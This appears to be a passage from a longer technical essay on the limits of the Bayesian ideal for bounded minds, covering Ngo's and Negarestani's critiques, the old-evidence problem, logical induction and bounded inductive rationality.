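The AI researcher Richard Ngo objects to what he calls strong Bayesianism, the view that Bayesian reasoning is an ideal that should guide how we think about less capable minds. In *Against strong bayesianism*, he considers a version of Blockhead, an imaginary machine from the philosopher Ned Block. The machine has a table listing the best action for every series of inputs it could receive in a million years. It would act perfectly for all that time, but studying it would teach us little about thinking, because it only looks things up. Ngo argues that the ideal predictor has the same defect, because it simulates every possible universe rather than reasoning, even if both methods give the same answers in the infinite limit.

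He also imagines Alice, who tries to follow the ideal literally. She concludes that she should ignore evidence she already has, consider every hypothesis about evil demons, calculate her probabilities to as many digits as possible, and stop making predictions in advance to test her ideas. Her Bayesian friend Bob keeps telling her to use common sense. Bob's advice is good, but it comes from experience with limited minds, not from the ideal.

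One commenter, like Yudkowsky, compared the ideal to a Carnot engine, and defended it as a useful target for people trying to correct faults in their own thinking. Another described working on a large company's spelling and grammar checker. The code was scattered over many files, and nobody remembered that it multiplied a prior by evidence. Once the commenter had worked this out, he or she became suspicious of two exponents that should have been equal but weren't. The developers had fitted them to data that overlapped with the test data, and fixing this improved the checker considerably.

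The checker is good evidence that Bayes' rule can help people find faults in a system. But its developers had already chosen the hypotheses, so it doesn't show how to find new ones.

### Models that are nearly true

In *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, Ngo objects to the assumption that every claim is either true or false. The Earth isn't flat, but it isn't exactly a sphere either, because its poles are about 21 km closer to its centre than its equator is. Someone who has measured it precisely must give a probability of almost zero to both "the Earth is a sphere" and "the Earth is flat", although the first is a far better description. Ngo would give degrees of truth to whole models, so that general relativity ranks above Newton's mechanics and Newton's above Aristotle's, even if none of them is exactly right. He sees Bayesianism as a special case that applies when people have already constructed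 all the relevant hypotheses and exactly one is true.

He thinks measuring evidence in bits has the same limitation. A few bits help a lot in guessing a stranger's name. But he argues that if everyone with a PhD in fundamental physics had contributed one usable bit about how to unify quantum physics and general relativity, they would have solved the problem many times over. Most of their work goes into constructing models. The example is not quite fair, because physicists also have very little data that could distinguish the candidate theories.

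The existing theory can answer part of this objection. Log loss already ranks false models by how well they predict, and a sphere with a small allowance for error predicts measurements of the Earth much better than a flat disc does. The regret bound doesn't require any hypothesis to be true, so a mixture of wrong models still predicts almost as well as the best of them. Ngo's description does fit the theorems about convergence to the true source, which assume that the source is among the hypotheses.

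Ngo points out that a model's loss depends heavily on the data used to test it. A spherical model of the Earth is excellent for astronomical calculations but useless for deciding where to ski. He admits that he can't define degrees of truth and that Popper's attempt failed. Perhaps more important for a designer, a reply under his essay argues that when scientists have two models that are wrong in different ways, they usually want to build a third that combines the strengths of both. A Bayesian mixture averages the two models' predictions but doesn't build the third.

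### Negarestani's critique

The philosopher Reza Negarestani, in an essay for the journal Glass Bead, argues against the idea that induction alone could produce a mind. He names Solomonoff, Hutter and Yudkowsky among those who hold this view, but Yudkowsky is a poor example because he has dismissed direct approximations of Solomonoff induction as a dead end.

Negarestani starts from David Hume's problem of induction: no inference can both go beyond its premises and guarantee a true conclusion. Settling for probable conclusions does not help, because we would still need a reason to expect the probable outcome rather than the improbable one. He adds a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and first observed before 2050, or if it is blue and not observed before then. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds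 are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first claim implies that emeralds first observed later will be green, and the second implies that they will be blue. "Green" looks simpler only because our language has a basic word for it, and in a language built on "grue", "green" would need the longer definition.

Goodman's puzzle is another form of the problem of choosing a reference machine. Swapping the codes of the alternator and its 22-bit rival had the same effect as swapping "green" and "grue". Negarestani is right that no formal rule about simplicity solves this problem. Hume's argument is less of a problem for the regret bound, which doesn't assume that the future will resemble the past.

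Negarestani also argues that a purely inductive machine assumes, without justification, that its memory is reliable. Bertrand Russell observed that the world could have begun five minutes ago, with people who remembered a past that never happened. A predictor can give some weight to the hypothesis that its stored history is corrupted, but it has to judge that hypothesis using the same history, just as people have to rely on their own memories.

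Another of Negarestani's arguments, adapted from Putnam, uses Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic contains sentences that it can neither prove nor disprove. Negarestani concludes that a purely inductive machine could never know certain truths about the system it runs on. But a machine that can't prove a sentence can still give it a reasonable probability. Also, his critique applies only to machines that do nothing except induction. An AI could use Solomonoff induction for prediction and other methods for proving theorems or inventing concepts.

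### Adding hypotheses along the way

Defenders of the Bayesian ideal can therefore take hypotheses from a program search, a human expert or a language model, and judge them by the Bayesian standard.

Suppose a machine observing the sealed box starts with only the 5-bit coin-flipper program, and someone proposes the 12-bit alternator after the box has printed 0101010101. The machine can score the alternator on those digits as if it had been on the list from the start. Program length plus log loss is 12 bits for the alternator and 15 for the coin-flipper, so the alternator immediately has eight times the weight. The length penalty keeps the comparison fair because tailoring a program to known digits takes extra bits. Scientific theories have no agreed length, which is one reason to give them more credit for predicting something new than for fitting what their inventors already knew.

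Rescoring can't recover what the machine lost before the hypothesis was proposed. If nobody suggests the alternator until 500 digits have passed, the machine has lost 500 bits. A mixture that included the alternator from the start, with the same weight, would have lost at most 12 bits. Designers can compare two sources of hypotheses by the total loss each leads to on the same data. This supports the claim that the ideal remains a useful standard, but it doesn't help build the better source.

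### A distant digit of π

A machine may have the right hypothesis and still be unable to compute its predictions. For example, a short program can print the digits of π, so it has a high weight in the universal prior, but a machine with limited time can't run it long enough to reach a very distant digit. Bayes' rule requires the probability of the data under each hypothesis, and in this case the machine doesn't have that probability.

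Classical Bayesian theory rules out this situation by assuming logical omniscience, which means that a rational agent is certain of every logical and mathematical truth. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, illustrate the consequences with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Suppose that this is true. It is then a mathematical truth, and so it follows logically from any statement at all, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require a claim to be at least as probable as anything that implies it:

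P(the digit is a 7) ≥ P(1 + 1 = 2) = 1

If the claim is false, the same argument gives its negation a probability of 1. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly say 10%, but that breaks the laws of probability whether the claim is true or false.

A computer can find the 87,653rd digit quickly. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) uses a digit that is much harder to compute. An agent can take 0.6 points for certain, or a bet that pays 1 point if the 10^100th binary digit of π is 1 and nothing if it is 0. Under Bayesian decision theory, the agent should work out the digit and choose accordingly. At one step per digit, a computer doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 3 × 10^74 years. If nobody can predict the digit better than a coin toss, the bet is worth 0.5 points and the agent should take the 0.6.

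A designer could tell the machine to treat such digits as coin tosses, but its estimates would then break the laws of probability, which are supposed to define good reasoning. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues more generally that we can't expect estimates made with limited computing to follow these laws, because following them takes computation. A machine with limited computing needs a standard that allows some inconsistency but still separates good estimates from bad ones.

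### Evidence older than the theory

Logical omniscience also lies behind a puzzle about scientific evidence. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the difference. According to Fleisher (2021), in *Fragmentation and Old Evidence*, historical surveys suggest that physicists saw this as the most important evidence for the theory. In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that Bayes' rule gives it no weight at all. Let T be the theory and E the facts about the orbit. Einstein was already certain of E, so

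P(T | E) = P(E | T) × P(T) / P(E) = 1 × P(T) / 1 = P(T)

Einstein discovered that his equations implied Mercury's orbit. A logically omniscient reasoner would already know what the equations implied. The ideal predictor also has all its hypotheses from the start, so it never has to assess a new theory against old evidence.

Fleisher's solution is to divide a mind into separate compartments instead of treating it as a single set of probabilities. In one of his examples, Julie knows that her square room measures 9 feet on each side and knows how to calculate an area, but in the carpet shop she can't say how much carpet she needs. Fleisher's explanation is that the compartment she is using in the shop doesn't contain the rule for areas. Ngo's *Agents as webs of beliefs* similarly describes beliefs that are consistent with their neighbours but not necessarily with all the others.

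A physicist can use compartments deliberately, by assessing the theory in one that leaves out the facts about Mercury. Suppose that in this compartment the theory has a probability of 10%, and that the observed orbit has a 2% chance if the theory is false. Taking the orbit into account then raises the theory's probability to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 0.85

The physicist has to decide what else to leave out, such as other theories designed to fit Mercury, and the 2% depends on that choice. A machine with a stored history can more simply rescore the new theory on the old data, as it did with the alternator. But it still has to calculate what the theory implies about those data, which may take a long time.

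### Logical induction

Garrabrant and his colleagues at MIRI proposed a standard for reasoners who don't know all the consequences of their beliefs, in which probabilities are treated as market prices. For every sentence in a formal language, such as "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share that will be worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 10 cents represents a probability of 10%. A slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences each day, and the reasoner tries to set good prices before the proofs arrive.

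The traders in this market are computer programs. Each day a trader sees the prices and decides what to buy and sell. It must compute its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. We value a trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false to sentences that is consistent with what has been proved so far. A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount. A logical inductor is a reasoner that sets prices so that no such trader can exploit the market.

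This condition is weaker than the traditional one. Classical arguments for the laws of probability say that a rational person never accepts a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But anyone who knows a logical fact that the person doesn't can construct one. Logical induction allows such losses, as long as no efficient strategy can keep making money from them forever.

Several kinds of good reasoning follow from this one condition. If the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy at 40 and sell at 60 without ever risking more than 40 cents, so the price must settle. If a sentence costs 30 cents and its negation 50, a trader can buy both for 80 cents and be sure of a dollar, without knowing what the sentence means. If shares in "the nth digit of π is a 7" kept costing 15 cents for ever larger n, a trader could sell them for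 an average gain of 5 cents per share. The price must therefore approach 10 cents, provided that no efficient program can predict the digits.

The MIRI researchers also showed how to compute such prices. On each day n, their algorithm

1. takes the first n traders from a list of all the efficient ones;
2. scales down their trades so that none can lose more than a set budget;
3. combines them into one large trader, in which later traders on the list count for less;
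4. searches for prices at which the large trader can gain no more than 2^(−n) dollars, whatever turns out to be true.

Suitable prices always exist because traders must respond gradually to price changes. Without this rule, a sentence such as "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents today" might have no stable price, since traders would buy it below 50 cents and sell it at 50 or above. The large trader can't exploit the market because its total gains can't exceed 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or one dollar. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the large trader could too, so none of them can.

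### What the proofs guarantee and what they cost

Each sentence's probability converges, and the limits together obey the laws of probability. A sentence that the theorem prover can neither prove nor disprove has a limiting probability strictly between 0 and 1, which is how a machine can handle the sentences in Negarestani's argument from Gödel.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, also connect the limit with Solomonoff induction. They represent the digits of an unknown sequence with sentences that the axioms don't constrain. For some positive constant C, the limiting probability of every string x is at least C × M(x), so the limit predicts as well as the universal prior, to within a fixed number of bits. It also gives some probability to a class of uncomputable sequences that the universal prior excludes.

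A computer can calculate each day's prices, but the limiting prices are only limit-computable, so the reasoner can't tell when its prices are close to them. Garrabrant and his co-authors prove that no program can take any theorem and any threshold below a dollar, such as 99 cents, and calculate a date after which the theorem's price stays above that threshold. If one could, another program could use the dates to decide which sentences have proofs, which no program can do.

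The researchers describe their algorithm's running time as abysmal. To find prices by brute force, it checks each candidate set of prices against every way of assigning true or false to the traded sentences. For 100 sentences, that is about 10^30 combinations per candidate. Users also can't direct the algorithm to concentrate on one important question. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* adds that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a particular task.

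Ngo suggests that the money a trader earns might measure its degree of truth, but notes that traders are agents, not models. This distinction matters because the trader that buys both a sentence and its negation can make money without describing anything in the world.

### Bounded inductive rationality

A logical inductor only sets probabilities. Oesterheld and his co-authors apply similar ideas directly to choices. Their agent faces a series of decisions, and for each one it picks an option and estimates the reward it will get. A hypothesis in their theory recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent has to meet two conditions:

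- In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall further and further short of the promises in total.

Suppose that in every round the agent can either take a known sum or bet on a new, very distant binary digit of π, which pays 1 point if the digit is a 1. One hypothesis always recommends the known sum and promises exactly that amount. The promise is always met, so the agent must eventually estimate at least the known sum. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49 points. If the agent can't predict the digits, the bet pays 0.5 on average and this hypothesis gains 0.01 per test, so the agent can't reject it forever. The same is true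 for any other promise below 0.5. The agent therefore has to estimate at least the larger of 0.5 and the known sum, and it must also earn that much. In almost every round, it will have to bet when the known sum is below 0.5 and take the sum when it is above.

The theory also covers decisions that refer to the agent itself. Suppose one option gives half a point, and the other gives 1 point if the agent's program picks the first option and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew every logical truth would know which option it would choose, and would then have a reason to choose the other. The bounded agent avoids this contradiction and learns to take the half point.

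Oesterheld and colleagues construct their agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder makes the agent's choice, pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much lose their wealth, but small allowances let them bid again later. The agent takes only slightly longer to run than the hypotheses it considers, but under mild conditions, no agent can satisfy the criterion within the same time limit as all its hypotheses. Similarly, no computable predictor can learn everything that other computable predictors can.

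The guarantees hold only in the long run, so an agent can meet the criterion and still bet badly for its first million rounds. The criterion also covers only the reward for the current decision. An agent that must keep testing attractive promises without considering later consequences could do something irreversible, as an agent that explores every trap would.

### Repair or replacement?

Logical induction looks like a repair of the Bayesian ideal in the limit, where its probabilities become consistent and match the universal prior's guarantee. For a machine that never reaches the limit, it is closer to a replacement. At any finite time, the reasoner's estimates need not obey the laws of probability, and they can change as it thinks for longer, even without any new observation. *Radical Probabilism* concludes that good reasoning includes many more ways of changing one's mind than classical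 Bayesian updating.

An older proposal, bounded optimality, changes the goal to finding the program that would perform best on a given machine, given the machine's limits. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, suspected that simple designs that would act perfectly with enough time are poor starting points for finding such a program, but they had no proof. Oesterheld and his co-authors object that boundedly optimal agents are generally hard to design, whereas they can construct their own agents explicitly, but with guarantees that hold only in the long run.

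Neither logical induction nor bounded inductive rationality solves the problem of where hypotheses come from. The MIRI researchers acknowledge that logical inductors generate theories by brute force. If traders are listed from shortest program to longest, a 100-bit strategy will not enter the market until around day 10^30.
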